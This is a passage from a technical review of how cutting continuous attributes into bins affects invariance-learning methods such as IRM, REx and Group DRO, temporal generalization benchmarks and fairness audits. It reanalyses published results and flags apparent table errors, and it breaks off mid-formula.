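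### Discrepancies between the paper's tables

The summary table lists 46.5% with eight bins as REx's best result under linear drift, but the full results include 55.8% with four bins. Eight bins gave REx its best score under sine drift, so the summary may use the same number of bins for both columns.

With the higher figure, REx matches IRMv1 under linear drift instead of trailing it by nine points. The correction hardly affects the paper's main comparison, in which its own bin-free method's lead over the best binned method shrinks from 5.6 to 5.2 points.

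Several other entries look like copying errors:

- The result 42.73 ± 11.47 appears both for IRMv1 under sine drift and for REx under linear drift, each with 50 bins.
- REx's result with 100 bins under linear drift, 41.87 ± 0.48, is identical to its result with 1,000 bins in the third simulation.
- The standard deviation for REx with eight bins under linear drift is 7.50 in one table and 0.75 in another. The table above uses 7.50.

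The first two make the end of REx's linear column doubtful. IRMv1's decline under linear drift doesn't depend on any of these entries.

The published description of the data also contains an error. It centres the features at $y$ or $-y$ with labels of 0 and 1, which makes the two cases identical for label 0. ERM's score of 25% suggests that the experiment used labels of −1 and 1, because spurious features could then cause a model to misclassify examples with either label.

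### Coloured MNIST with continuous drift

The third simulation spreads the 50,000 images of Coloured MNIST over an index from 0 to 1,000. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time throughout, while colour's agreement follows a line or a sine wave. Lin and colleagues report both training and test accuracy, here for REx:

| Bins | Images per bin | Linear, training | Linear, test | Sine, training | Sine, test |
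|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 83.1% | 45.5% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 12,500 | 82.8% | 47.1% | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 6,250 | 82.1% | 49.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| 16 | 3,125 | 82.3% | 47.9% | 81.6% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 500 | 80.5% | 49.1% | 80.9% | 48.7% |
| 500 | 100 | 79.2% | 42.6% | 81.5% | 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 79.0% | 41.9% | 80.0% | 42.2% |

REx does best with 4 to 8 bins, but the differences between 2 and 16 bins are small. Under linear drift, 100 bins work as well as 8, and performance declines somewhere between 100 and 500. Under sine drift, accuracy has already fallen by about five points at 100 bins.

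By the formula above, a test accuracy of 49% means the model followed colour in 40% of conflicts, and 42% means it did so in about half. So using too many bins made REx rely more on colour, but it still did much better than ERM, which scored 13.5% under linear drift and 16.1% under sine drift. At every number of bins, REx scored well below the 75% achievable from shape, so over-splitting explains only part of its shortfall.

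IRMv1's test accuracy was between 46% and 50% for every number of bins. Its training accuracy was also close to 50%, even with two bins of 25,000 images, so it had learned almost nothing. Binning can't be the reason, since IRM reached 66.9% on the original Coloured MNIST with two environments of similar size. Setting the penalty weight too high could produce this result, but Lin and colleagues list training settings only for their own method.

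Group DRO failed differently, scoring 99.2% in training and 30.3% at test with 16 bins under linear drift. Because some labels were flipped at random, the network could not have reached that training score from shape and colour alone, so it must have memorised individual images.

Lin and colleagues suspected that overfitting was affecting their results, so they repeated the experiment with less flexible models. They passed the images through a fixed, pretrained image network, ResNet18, and trained only a linear layer on its output. The table compares test accuracy for the best of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bins with accuracy when each index value is its own environment.

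| Method and drift | Best binned result | Raw index |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, linear | 52.1% (8 bins) | 47.0% |
| IRMv1, sine | 52.4% (2 bins) | 48.0% |
| REx, linear | 39.3% (4 bins) | 47.0% |
| REx, sine | 62.2% (4 bins) | 46.1% |

IRMv1 now reached about 76% accuracy in training, which supports the view that its earlier failure came from training the full network. Coarse bins improved its test accuracy by four or five points. They improved REx's by 16 points under sine drift, the largest gain in this table.

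REx under linear drift is the exception, because its best binned result is almost eight points below its score on the raw index. Sampling noise can't easily explain why finer groups would help. The standard deviation of the binned result is 4.0 points, so part of the gap could be chance. IRMv1 and REx also have the same score on the raw index, 46.95%, so a copying error is possible.

### Choosing the number of bins afterwards

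The summary tables report results for the best of four bin counts, apparently chosen by test accuracy, which favors the binned methods. If the four settings were equally good and each reported mean had a standard error of four points, about what three runs with a standard deviation of seven points would give, the best of the four means would exceed the true accuracy by about four points on average.

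Someone binning real data must choose the number of bins without seeing the test results. The simulations offer limited help with this choice, because the best number varied between methods and drifts. For Group DRO on continuous Coloured MNIST, the best number was 16 under linear drift and two under sine drift, with almost the same accuracy in both cases.

They also leave open how the limit on bins grows with the sample size. REx's decline under linear drift on Coloured MNIST begins between 100 and 500 bins. This range includes $\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$, so it is consistent with the $\sqrt{n}$ threshold in Proposition 1, but a rule based on a minimum number of images per bin would fit equally well. Repeating the experiment with 5,000 images would help to distinguish the two, because a $\sqrt{n}$ limit would fall by a factor of about three and a limit set by images per bin would fall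 by a factor of ten.

### What a new bin adds

None of the three simulations moves the cut points while keeping the number of bins fixed. Linear drift would be a poor setting for such a test because, if the index is evenly spread, the average agreement in two bins differs by half the total change wherever the cut falls. Sine drift would be a better setting, because the position of half-cycle bins determines how much of the drift appears as a difference between bins. An experiment could shift these bins in small steps and measure how much accuracy each method loses.

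A simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of what makes an additional environment useful. The data have ten predictors. One to three of them influence the outcome in the same way in every environment, and the outcome influences the rest. For each predictor, the paper's method compares these two explanations, allowing the outcome's influence to differ between environments. The simulation starts with one environment, adds an identical second one, and then adds a third in which every spurious relationship has the opposite sign.

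The third environment helped far more than the second. Three environments of 25 observations each, including the reversed one, improved recovery of the true causes more than two identical environments of 50 each, despite the smaller total sample. When there was only one true cause, recovery from the identical environments was poor regardless of sample size. For binning, this favours cutting the attribute where the relationship changes over cutting it where the relationship is uniform.

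The comparison with binning is imperfect, however, because each new environment in this simulation brings new observations, whereas a new cut only divides the existing ones. A complete reversal is also a much stronger contrast than neighbouring bins on a smooth drift would provide. In a further simulation with two to ten environments, Zhang and colleagues found that invariance methods did better with more environments, stronger differences between them and 200 observations in each instead of 50. Binning a fixed sample can't increase both the number of environments and their size.

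The identical environment sometimes improved recovery slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to their prior, which favours the invariant explanation more strongly as the number of environments grows. Cuts that add no information can therefore still change a result because of how a method counts environments, as they did in the summed test of Pfister and colleagues.

Pfister and colleagues warn that when the change points are unknown, using clustering or change-point detection to define environments can reduce the power of invariant causal prediction or invalidate its error guarantee. ZIN's learned groups worked well when the drift was a single jump, but finding good cut points along a gradual drift is harder. Equal-width bins avoid this search, but their cut points are set without regard to where the relationship changes.

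## Binning choices and results on real datasets

On real data nobody knows where the drift changes, so researchers usually cut the index variable at round numbers. Lin and colleagues did this for three datasets, each with a test set that covers a range of the index missing from the training set.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Index variable | Training range | Test range | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
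| House prices | Whether a house costs more than the average for the same year | Year built | 1900–1950 | 1950–2000 | Five decades |
| Insurance fraud | Whether a vehicle claim is fraudulent | Customer's age | 19–49 | 50–64 | Five-year bands |
| Alipay server load | Whether processor use exceeds 13% | Minute of the day | All other hours | 10:00–15:00 | Hours |

The Alipay data come from the company's cloud service, which adds processors before a forecast rise in demand. There are 30 records for each of the day's 1,440 minutes, so an hourly bin holds 1,800 records. The training set has 19 such bins.

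Lin and colleagues chose the Alipay test window because the workload varies most then, but they don't explain any of their bin widths. They do say that merging neighbouring index values is hard when nobody knows how the spurious relationship changes.

All three index variables are safe to cut in one respect, because a house's price doesn't affect when it was built, fraud doesn't affect age, and server load doesn't affect the time. But the year built is also an input to the house-price model, and a model that keeps the exact year can meet the invariance condition automatically. It would then have to extrapolate to unseen years.

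### What changing the number of bins did

Lin and colleagues varied the number of bins on the house price and insurance fraud datasets. The table gives test accuracy and standard deviation over three runs. ERM, which uses no bins, scored 73.9% on house prices and 72.8% on insurance fraud.

| Bins | IRMv1, houses | REx, houses | IRMv1, insurance | REx, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 71.0 ± 0.1 | 71.5 ± 1.4 | 74.4 ± 1.3 |
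| 5 | 73.5 ± 1.4 | 71.3 ± 1.2 | 68.4 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
| 10 | 73.0 ± 1.9 | 70.5 ± 0.3 | 67.3 ± 1.6 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |
| 25 | 74.4 ± 2.1 | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 1.8 | 73.0 ± 0.2 |
| 50 | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 0.9 | 52.1 ± 2.1 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |

IRMv1 falls 19 points on insurance fraud, which is far too much to be chance, and most of the drop happens between 10 and 25 bins. It rises 2.7 points on house prices, about 1.3 standard errors, so that change may be noise. REx's results barely change on either dataset.

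The 50-bin scores are identical to those Lin and colleagues report for the raw index. That makes sense if the data record whole years, because the training ranges span only about 50 building years and 30 ages, so 50 bins give each year or age its own environment.

IRMv1's training accuracy on insurance fraud was 55.0% with the raw index, compared with 75.2% in the main binned experiment. As on continuous Coloured MNIST, the network learned little even about the training data.

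We can only guess why this happened on one dataset and not the other. Noise in small bins could have pushed IRMv1 towards predicting 50% for every claim, which carries no penalty. Real differences between ages would have the same effect. If younger customers commit more fraud for reasons that the other features don't capture, no useful predictor built on those features is optimal at every age. The house-price labels compare each house with the average for its year, which removes much of the equivalent difference between years.

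The house-price penalty may also have been too weak to matter. With the raw index, IRMv1 scored 82.5% in training, almost the same as ERM's 82.4%. Lin and colleagues report neither the fraud rate by age nor IRMv1's penalty weight, so their results can't settle the question.

The Alipay experiments compared only hourly and one-minute bins. IRMv1 scored 66.5% with hourly bins and 66.2% with one-minute bins, while REx scored 65.9% and 64.0%. All four scores were well above ERM's 57.4%. Cutting each bin from 1,800 records to 30 lowered IRMv1's score by only 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because server load differs enough between times of day to stand out from the noise. The minimum number of examples needed per bin may therefore vary by dataset.

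Neither cut separates the records by date. If the 30 records for each minute come from different days, every bin averages over those days and hides any drift between them.

### How the bins shaped the comparison

The main insurance fraud experiment supposedly used five-year age bands, but it may have used three-year bands. Five-year bands would divide ages 19 to 49 into about six bins, yet REx's main result of 73.2% and its standard deviation exactly match its appendix result for ten bins. IRMv1's main score also matches its ten-bin result.

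REx scored 74.4% with two bins. This raises its lead over ERM, which Lin and colleagues call slight, from 0.4 to 1.6 points. It also narrows the gap to their own bin-free method, which scored 75.0%, from 1.8 to 0.6 points.

The ranking of methods on house prices also depends on the bins. IRMv1 scores half a point below ERM with decade bins and 1.5 points above it with single-year bins. Lin and colleagues name Group DRO as the best of the existing methods on this dataset, at 74.8%, but IRMv1 scored 75.4% with single-year bins. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs (ERM's standard deviation is 5.0 points), so none of these rankings is reliable.

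Lin and colleagues reported results for one fixed cut on each real dataset, whereas in their simulations they reported the best of several. A fairer comparison would choose the number of bins separately for each method, for example by holding out the last training decade.

The appendix contains a more serious error. Its row for the bin-free method lists 60.95% for house prices and 76.25% for insurance fraud, but these are the method's scores under linear and sine drift in the logit simulation. Anyone relying on that row would conclude that the method scores below every binned result on house prices, when its score in the main results is 79.3%.

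### Sliding windows of years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six prediction tasks in which models train on earlier data and are tested on later data. One task is to predict gender from American high-school yearbook portraits, with training data from 1930 to 1970 and test data up to 2013. Another is to classify land use in satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2015 and test data from 2016 to 2017.

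Yao and colleagues argue that a single year need not be an environment of its own, because consecutive years may have the same distribution. They use sliding windows instead. A window of $L$ time stamps moves along a sequence of $T$, one step at a time, giving

$$T - L + 1$$

overlapping environments. The windows cover five years for the yearbook portraits, three for satellite images, two for news headlines and four for preprint titles. Yao and colleagues say that overlapping windows capture gradual change, but they don't explain the particular lengths.

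To protect patients' privacy, the hospital records give only a three-year range for each admission, so researchers cannot make finer bins.

Overlapping windows add environments without making each one smaller, which ordinary bins can't do. But neighbouring five-year windows share four years, so they add little new information. Over 40 years of steady drift, the variance in a feature's agreement with the label would be about 18% lower across 36 overlapping windows than across eight separate ones. The paper lists only ten windows for the yearbook task, although its formula gives 36, so it isn't clear which windows the models used.

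Yao and colleagues also tried non-overlapping windows. The table gives average test accuracy, except for mortality, where it gives the area under the ROC curve (50 is chance).

| Task | ERM | IRM, overlapping | IRM, separate | Group DRO, overlapping | Group DRO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.7 | 43.9 | 48.7 |
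| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 54.0 |
| Hospital mortality | 72.9 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| News headlines | 70.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Preprint titles | 45.9 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 36.1 |

Overlapping windows usually did better than separate ones, but many of the differences are within the noise. For example, IRM's three-point gain on the yearbook portraits is only about 1.3 standard errors. The clearest result was on satellite images, where separate windows instead improved both IRM and Group DRO by nearly five points. For IRM, that gain is over six standard errors and roughly halves its gap to ERM. On preprint titles, IRM did better with separate windows and Group DRO with overlapping ones.

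Shortening the windows also had mixed effects. On the yearbook portraits, going from five years to two lowered IRM from 80.5% to 79.5% and Group DRO from 77.1% to 73.4%. On satellite images, going from three years to two raised IRM from 45.0% to 48.5% and Group DRO from 43.9% to 45.2%.

The satellite results may reflect how often recent images are sampled rather than invariance. Yao and colleagues draw training examples equally from every window, and the final training year, 2015, appears in only one overlapping window, while most years appear in three. With 12 overlapping windows and equally many images per year, 2015 would supply under 3% of the training examples. With five separate windows, it would supply 7% to 10%. The most recent images are probably the most useful for predicting 2016 and 2017, so separate windows could help simply by using more of them.

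### Binning in applied work since 2025

Later studies binned some of the same data differently. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) divides the yearbook portraits into 21 four-year bins and trains on the first 16. If the bins start in 1930, the training data extend to 1993, more than two decades later than in Wild-Time, so accuracies from the two aren't comparable. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) also applies IRM and Group DRO to Wild-Time data, and its Group DRO minimises the worst loss over earlier time stamps.

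The number of bins chosen for one dataset can determine the number used for others. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) uses clinical notes that are grouped into three-year intervals because of de-identification. It drops the last interval, which has too little data, and keeps four. For consistency, it also divides European legislation and preprints into four intervals each. One of the legislation intervals runs from 1958 to 1985 and another from 2011 to 2016.

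*CARE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bins two variables at once. Its model, trained with an IRM-style penalty, predicts whether a pedestrian or cyclist will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. Precipitation is cut into three equal-count bins, to keep the groups balanced and in order, and the day into four six-hour periods. The groups formed by combining the two are no longer balanced. Of the 28,272 training examples, the largest group has 4,396 and the smallest has 97. A random batch of 256 would contain, on average, less than one example from the smallest group, so the penalty for that group would be extremely noisy.

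*TIF*, the malware study, groups apps by observation date and compares monthly bins, quarterly bins and equal-sized splits into 4, 8 or 12 parts. The choice is difficult because the mix of malware families changes from month to month. Short bins can differ because they contain different families, even if every feature keeps the same relation to the label within each family. Long bins average over changes in the family mix, but also over any real drift.

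Some applied work uses existing groups instead of cutting a continuous attribute into bins. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predict damaging vibrations in oil and gas drilling from surface measurements. They treat each of six training wells as an environment and test on three others. IRM reduced the prediction error by about 8% compared with an ordinary model. They didn't try cutting the wells by depth or time, although rock and bit wear can change within a well. A well is therefore also a coarse bin, and IRM can't detect a relationship that changes with depth in the same way in every well.

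### Test accuracy as evidence of invariance

Nobody knows which features are invariant for house prices or insurance claims, so researchers infer them from test accuracy. For example, Lin and colleagues take high training accuracy and low test accuracy on house prices as a sign that REx learned spurious features, though overfitting could produce the same pattern.

Higher test accuracy also does not require invariance. On the yearbook portraits, stochastic weight averaging had the best average score, 84.3%, compared with 80.5% for IRM. This method averages a network's parameters during training and does not use time information.

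An invariant model can also do worse than one that uses a spurious feature, if that feature still predicts the outcome in the test period. For example, customers aged 50 may be similar enough to those aged 49 that a pattern is still useful, even though it will eventually fail.

Yao and colleagues tested whether change over time explains the loss of accuracy by also training ERM on data from all periods. This raised accuracy on later data for most tasks, as expected, but lowered it from 61.3% to 57.2% for hospital readmission. Better accuracy on that task is therefore weak evidence that a method has overcome a shift.

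*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can pass as invariant if the bins don't vary the right factors, so a good result is limited evidence of invariance. Gao and colleagues do not treat their penalty as evidence of invariance, even though their model scored 80.6% on a combination of weather and time of day absent from its training data.

A more direct check is whether the index variable still helps predict the label once the model's features are known. For insurance fraud, one could train two predictors, the first on the learned features and the second on those features plus the customer's exact age, then compare them on held-out claims. If adding age improves prediction, the features violate the invariance condition, even if the violation wasn't visible across the five-year bands. A lack of improvement may mean that the features are invariant over the ages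 tested, but it may also mean that they already encode age.

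## Fairness audits: how the grouping changes the measured disparity

To check whether a model treats people of different ages or skin tones alike, fairness auditors also usually divide the continuous attribute into groups and compare the model's results between them. Audits are useful evidence about binning because an auditor can score one fixed model under several groupings, so any change in the measured disparity comes from the grouping alone.

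### Equal treatment is not invariance

Audits use several definitions of equal treatment. Demographic parity requires the model to predict the positive label at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The invariance condition, applied to a model's predictions, requires that among examples with the same prediction, the same share actually have the positive label in every group.

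A single classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the others. An example is one that predicts the label of the tinted digits from shape alone, when the digits are split into two groups at a colour intensity of 0.5.

| Shape-only classifier | Dark bin | Bright bin |
|---|---|---|
| Images predicted to have label 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 25% |
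| Share with label 1 among those predicted to have it | 50% | 90% |

The classifier satisfies equalised odds but violates both demographic parity and the invariance condition. An audit can therefore show what a cut hides about a model's outputs, but not whether the model's features are invariant. A disparity is also not always an error. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that when a disease is more common in one group, even a perfectly calibrated and unbiased model violates demographic parity.

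### Fitting cut points to the disparity

FairGroups, the method of Shilova and colleagues, chooses the bins whose rates of positive outcomes differ most, weighting each bin by its size. Let $r(A)$ be the rate of positive outcomes at attribute value $A$. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r(A)) = \text{variance between bins} + \text{average variance within bins}.$$

The total doesn't depend on the cuts, so maximising the first part also minimises the second, which a comparison between bins cannot detect.

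With two bins, the variance between them is $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$, where $\pi$ is one bin's share of the population and $D$ is the gap between their rates. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is small when one bin holds few people, so a small minority can score low despite a large gap. Separating out 1% of people whose rate differs from everyone else's by 60 percentage points scores 0.0036, while an even split with a 15-point gap scores 0.0056. FairGroups would choose the even split and hide the small group's gap.

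Shilova and colleagues first tested the method on 50,000 synthetic examples with five true intervals. They measured agreement with the Rand index, the share of pairs of examples that two partitions either both put in one bin or both separate. FairGroups scored 0.99 when the attribute was evenly spread and 0.97 when it was bell-shaped. The faster k-means version scored 0.97 and 0.80 in the same two cases. Two unrelated partitions with these bin sizes would score about 0.64 and 0.54, so the 0.80 reflects weaker agreement than it appears to. The researchers also gave both methods the correct number of bins, which an auditor would not know in practice.

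In their main experiment, Shilova and colleagues used a neural network to predict the label "Attractive" for 84,602 CelebA photographs of women. They chose this label as an illustration because its annotations are biased. A proprietary algorithm estimated skin tone from each photograph. For the six-group comparison, they used the individual typology angle, $\arctan((L-50)/b)$ in degrees, where $L$ is lightness and $b$ runs from blue to yellow. They treated the six Fitzpatrick types as fixed intervals of this angle. The table gives the between-group variance they report for the network's predictions.

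| Attribute and number of groups | Conventional cuts | K-means | FairGroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness, two groups | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Typology angle, six groups | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| Lightness and hue, four groups | 0.054 | not reported | 0.084 |

The placement of the cut matters most with two groups, where moving it away from the conventional lightness of 60 raises the variance by three quarters. With six groups, the variance is 18% higher than with the Fitzpatrick types.

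Cuts fitted and scored on the same data can exaggerate a disparity, because they also fit the noise in that data. Shilova and colleagues checked this with 26,906 photographs from another collection, FFHQ. On these photographs, six groups fitted on CelebA had a variance of 0.090, compared with 0.093 for groups fitted on FFHQ itself and 0.079 for the Fitzpatrick types. The fitted cuts therefore carry over well to new photographs, although the same network supplied the predictions for both collections.

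### A disadvantaged group that the usual thresholds hide

The four-group comparison shows how the choice of thresholds can hide a disadvantage to a whole group. The conventional version divides people at a skin lightness of 60 and a hue angle of 55 degrees, which separates redder from yellower skin. With these thresholds, only one of the four groups has a clearly below-average rate of positive predictions. A second group's rate is close to average, so an auditor would conclude that the model does not disadvantage it.

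FairGroups moves the boundaries and finds two disadvantaged groups. The second lies in the same quarter of the colour space as the conventional group that appeared unaffected, but its rate is about 20 percentage points below average. The conventional group also included people with higher rates, who offset the disadvantage. A drifting colour looks stable for the same reason when a time bin covers a whole cycle.

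Pooling can also hide a disparity that training has made worse. With cuts fitted to the original labels, people with lightness below 43 were further below average in the network's predictions than in the labels. A single cut at 60 would average these people with many others who have medium skin tones.

### Dependence that remains after correction

Shilova and colleagues also used the groups to correct the model. Their procedure adjusts the scores within each group so that the groups' score distributions become more alike. They then measured how strongly the corrected predictions still depended on the exact typology angle, using the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation:

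$$\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y, A) = \sup_{f,\,g}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(\hat Y),\, g(A)\big).$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $A$ is the attribute, and $f$ and $g$ are any functions of them with finite, non-zero variance. The measure is 0 only if the prediction and attribute are independent, so it detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses, such as a rate that falls and then rises as the attribute increases. Its definition uses no bins, so it can also detect dependence among values that an audit would group into one bin.

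| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Area under precision–recall curve | HGR dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.793 | 0.824 | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.095 |
| K-means | 0.783 | 0.813 | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 0.781 | 0.811 | 0.039 |

After correction, 75% of the original dependence remains with the Fitzpatrick groups, 52% with k-means and 31% with FairGroups. This remaining dependence would lie entirely within groups if the correction made the score distributions identical in every group, but the procedure tolerates a small difference between groups, so some of it may lie between them. All three corrections lower accuracy by about one point, so the main difference is in how much dependence each grouping hides.

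Cochran's estimate that six strata remove 92% of the bias would have been a poor guide here, because it is about a difference in means rather than HGR dependence.

The absolute numbers in these results are inconsistent. A variance of 0.092 between groups would imply an HGR dependence of at least 0.61 for a yes-or-no prediction, yet the reported value before correction is 0.126. The paper also describes both groups under the lightness cut at 60 as close to the average, but a variance of 0.045 would mean they typically differ from it by 21 points. The real-data tables may list standard deviations instead of variances, which would explain the second mismatch but not all of the first. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that there is no known way to estimate HGR accurately for continuous attributes, but estimation error is unlikely to explain such a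 large gap. The ranking of the partitions would be the same with standard deviations, so it is more reliable than the size of the differences.

### Cut points that balance the groups

Asudeh and colleagues' "unbiased binning" has the opposite aim. It gives every bin the same demographic make-up so that, for example, knowing a person's income bin in a shared dataset doesn't help anyone infer their group.

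To find the possible cut points, the algorithm sorts people by income and tracks the running share of one group. It allows a cut only where that share equals the share in the whole dataset. In the earlier example of sixteen people, the shares match after the sixth, eighth, twelfth and fourteenth person. Any two of these positions enclose a balanced bin, and the algorithm chooses the combination of cuts that makes the bin sizes most equal.

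Exact balance is often impossible. On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, with credit amount as the attribute and sex as the group, no exactly balanced solution existed in about a third of cases, or in nearly 60% with more bins. On synthetic data, when two groups' averages differed by one standard deviation, only one of 30 datasets had a solution.

Asudeh and colleagues therefore also allow each group's share of a bin to differ from its overall share by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With the sixteen people and $\varepsilon = 0.17$, cuts after the fifth, eighth and twelfth person give bins of five, three, four and four instead of six, two, four and four. On German Credit, a solution always existed with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, and the bins were usually nearly equal in size. Equal-count bins had imbalances of about 8 points.

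Training on the balanced bins also made a model's predictions more equal. Asudeh and colleagues cut age, credit amount and loan duration into six bins each and trained a logistic regression to predict which applicants were high-risk. Halving the imbalance of the bins reduced the gap between men and women in favourable predictions from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

Part of that improvement came from the model classifying far fewer people as high-risk, which limits how large the gap between the sexes can be. The reported difference and ratio between the sexes imply that the share classified as high-risk fell from about 12% of men and 18% of women to about 6% of each. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

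### What balancing would do to an invariance method

IRM and REx rely on differences between bins, so whether balancing harms them depends on what it equalises. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the two environments already have the same proportion of red images. Balancing bins by colour alone would preserve the difference the methods rely on, because colour could still agree with the label 90% of the time in one bin and 80% in the other.

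Balancing every combination of colour and label would remove that contrast. Colour would then agree with the label 85% of the time in both bins, so neither IRM nor REx would favour shape. In the example where colour's agreement drifts in a cycle, the running share of agreeing images returns to its overall value only at the end of each full cycle. The balancing algorithm would allow cuts only at those points, so the bins would hide the drift completely.

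Balancing the bins can help when it equalises something that affects how hard the examples are to classify. In the earlier example, having an equal share of smudged digits in every bin would remove the misleading difference in the error rate of predicting from shape.

FairGroups comes closer to what REx needs, but with the original outcome it would not separate the environments in Coloured MNIST, because half the images in each environment have label 1. If the outcome were instead whether a colour-only model classified the image correctly, the variance between bins would be the variance of that model's error rate, weighted by bin size, and the best single cut would fall between the two environments. This resembles the learned groupings that maximise an invariance penalty, which also depend on a suitable reference model.

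### Age thresholds in medical imaging

Many medical-imaging audits split patients into two age groups at 60. *FairREAD* (2024) does so "for simplicity" on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. *FairMedFM* (2024) also uses 60 by default, but 50 and 75 for two of its datasets, mainly to balance the test sets and keep enough patients in each group. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of ten datasets, uses 60 for several smaller datasets and 75 for a set of retinal scans in which every patient is over 55.

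The CheXpert figures in MEDFAIR show what a cut at 60 combines.

| Age | Share of images | Share with an abnormal finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.8% | 78.6% |
| 20–40 | 16.1% | 79.6% |
| 40–60 | 31.1% | 87.6% |
| 60–80 | 39.0% | 93.0% |
| 80+ | 13.1% | 96.3% |

With one cut at 60, the shares become about 85% and 94%, a gap of 9 points, compared with 18 between the youngest and oldest bands. Merging groups cannot increase the largest gap in rates, because the merged rate is a weighted average of the original rates. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives a similar example from lending, in which people under 30 as a whole do no worse than people over 60, but those aged 20 to 25 face large disparities.

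A model can also be fair at the chosen threshold and unfair at others. *Fair Forests* (2017) compared decision trees trained for fairness using age split at one threshold with trees trained for fairness using numeric age. The trees that used numeric age were fairer at the original threshold and at the others.

Finer groups are often too small to audit. MEDFAIR's PAPILA dataset has 420 eye photographs, a fifth of them for testing. On average, that leaves about 36 test images from patients under 60, only about three of which show glaucoma. The measured age gap in AUC (area under the ROC curve) ranged from 25 to 45 points across the eleven methods, but three positive images are too few to make these differences meaningful. The same problem arises with skin type. In Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,012 skin images, the darkest of the six types would have about 64 test images, six of them malignant.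 *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* uses a different dataset and merges the six types into three for this reason.

The choice of groups can change the measured disparity more than a new training method does. *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning* evaluated one baseline model for 38 eye diseases under four divisions of patients by age. The model's average disparity was 44.3%, 38.4%, 24.4% and 14.8% under the four divisions. The study's fairer model reduced the first figure only to 31.9%. The baseline's maximum disparity did not fall steadily across the same divisions. It was 131.8%, 134.4%, 105.3% and 185.0%.

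Changing the bins may affect the ranking of models less than it affects their disparity scores. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) compared results with 20, 50 and 100 bins, though it binned the predictions rather than the attribute. Finer bins gave higher disparities but did not change the ranking of the methods.

Some audits use exact age instead of age groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* fits one logistic regression of the model's predictions on age for patients with the disease and another for those without it. The average size of the two slopes measures how much the error rates change with age. This measure detects only steady trends, so it can be zero for a model that does worst on both the youngest and the oldest patients, a pattern that three age bins would reveal.

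*Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra et al., 2026) used this measure to test Group DRO with ten-year age bins. For a model detecting enlarged hearts, the odds of a positive prediction changed by about 32% per decade of age under ERM and 21% under Group DRO. When the training and test patients differed greatly in age, Group DRO lost this advantage, with a change of 36% against 32% for ERM. On CheXpert it kept a small advantage, with 16% against 18%. The bin width may not be the main cause of the lost advantage, because the ten-year groups were not crossed with the diagnosis and the age shift would have left some of them with few training images.

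## Methods that keep the attribute continuous, compared with binning

Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL), the bin-free method of Lin and colleagues, compares the dates found with different labels, whereas binned methods compare the labels found at different dates. Grouping by label avoids tiny groups, because a dataset may have only one image per date but thousands per label.

### Predicting the date

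Suppose each image in Coloured MNIST has a date $t$ between 0 and 1, and colour's agreement with the label falls steadily from 90% at $t = 0$ to 70% at $t = 1$. Images whose colour agrees with their label then have an average date of 0.479, and the others have an average date of 0.583. Knowing the label of a red image therefore helps slightly in guessing its date. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time at every date, so if an image's shape is known, also knowing its label doesn't help in guessing its date.

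CIL turns this difference into a penalty:

1. A network $h$ predicts the date from the learned features $\Phi(X)$.
2. A network $g$ predicts the date from the same features and the label.
3. The penalty is the squared error of $h$ minus the squared error of $g$.
4. The feature extractor $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$ learn to predict the label while keeping the penalty small.

The full objective is

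$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(w(\Phi(X)),Y\big)+\lambda\Big(\big(h(\Phi(X))-t\big)^2-\big(g(\Phi(X),Y)-t\big)^2\Big)\Big].$$

The error of $g$ has a minus sign in the objective, so maximising over $g$ makes it predict the date as well as it can. Training alternates between one gradient step for $g$ and one for everything else. Lin and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't match this objective, and an implementation should follow the objective instead. The pseudocode trains $g$ to increase its own error and leaves $g$ out of the loss for $\Phi$, which would reward features that reveal the date.

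With the best possible $h$ and $g$, the penalty equals

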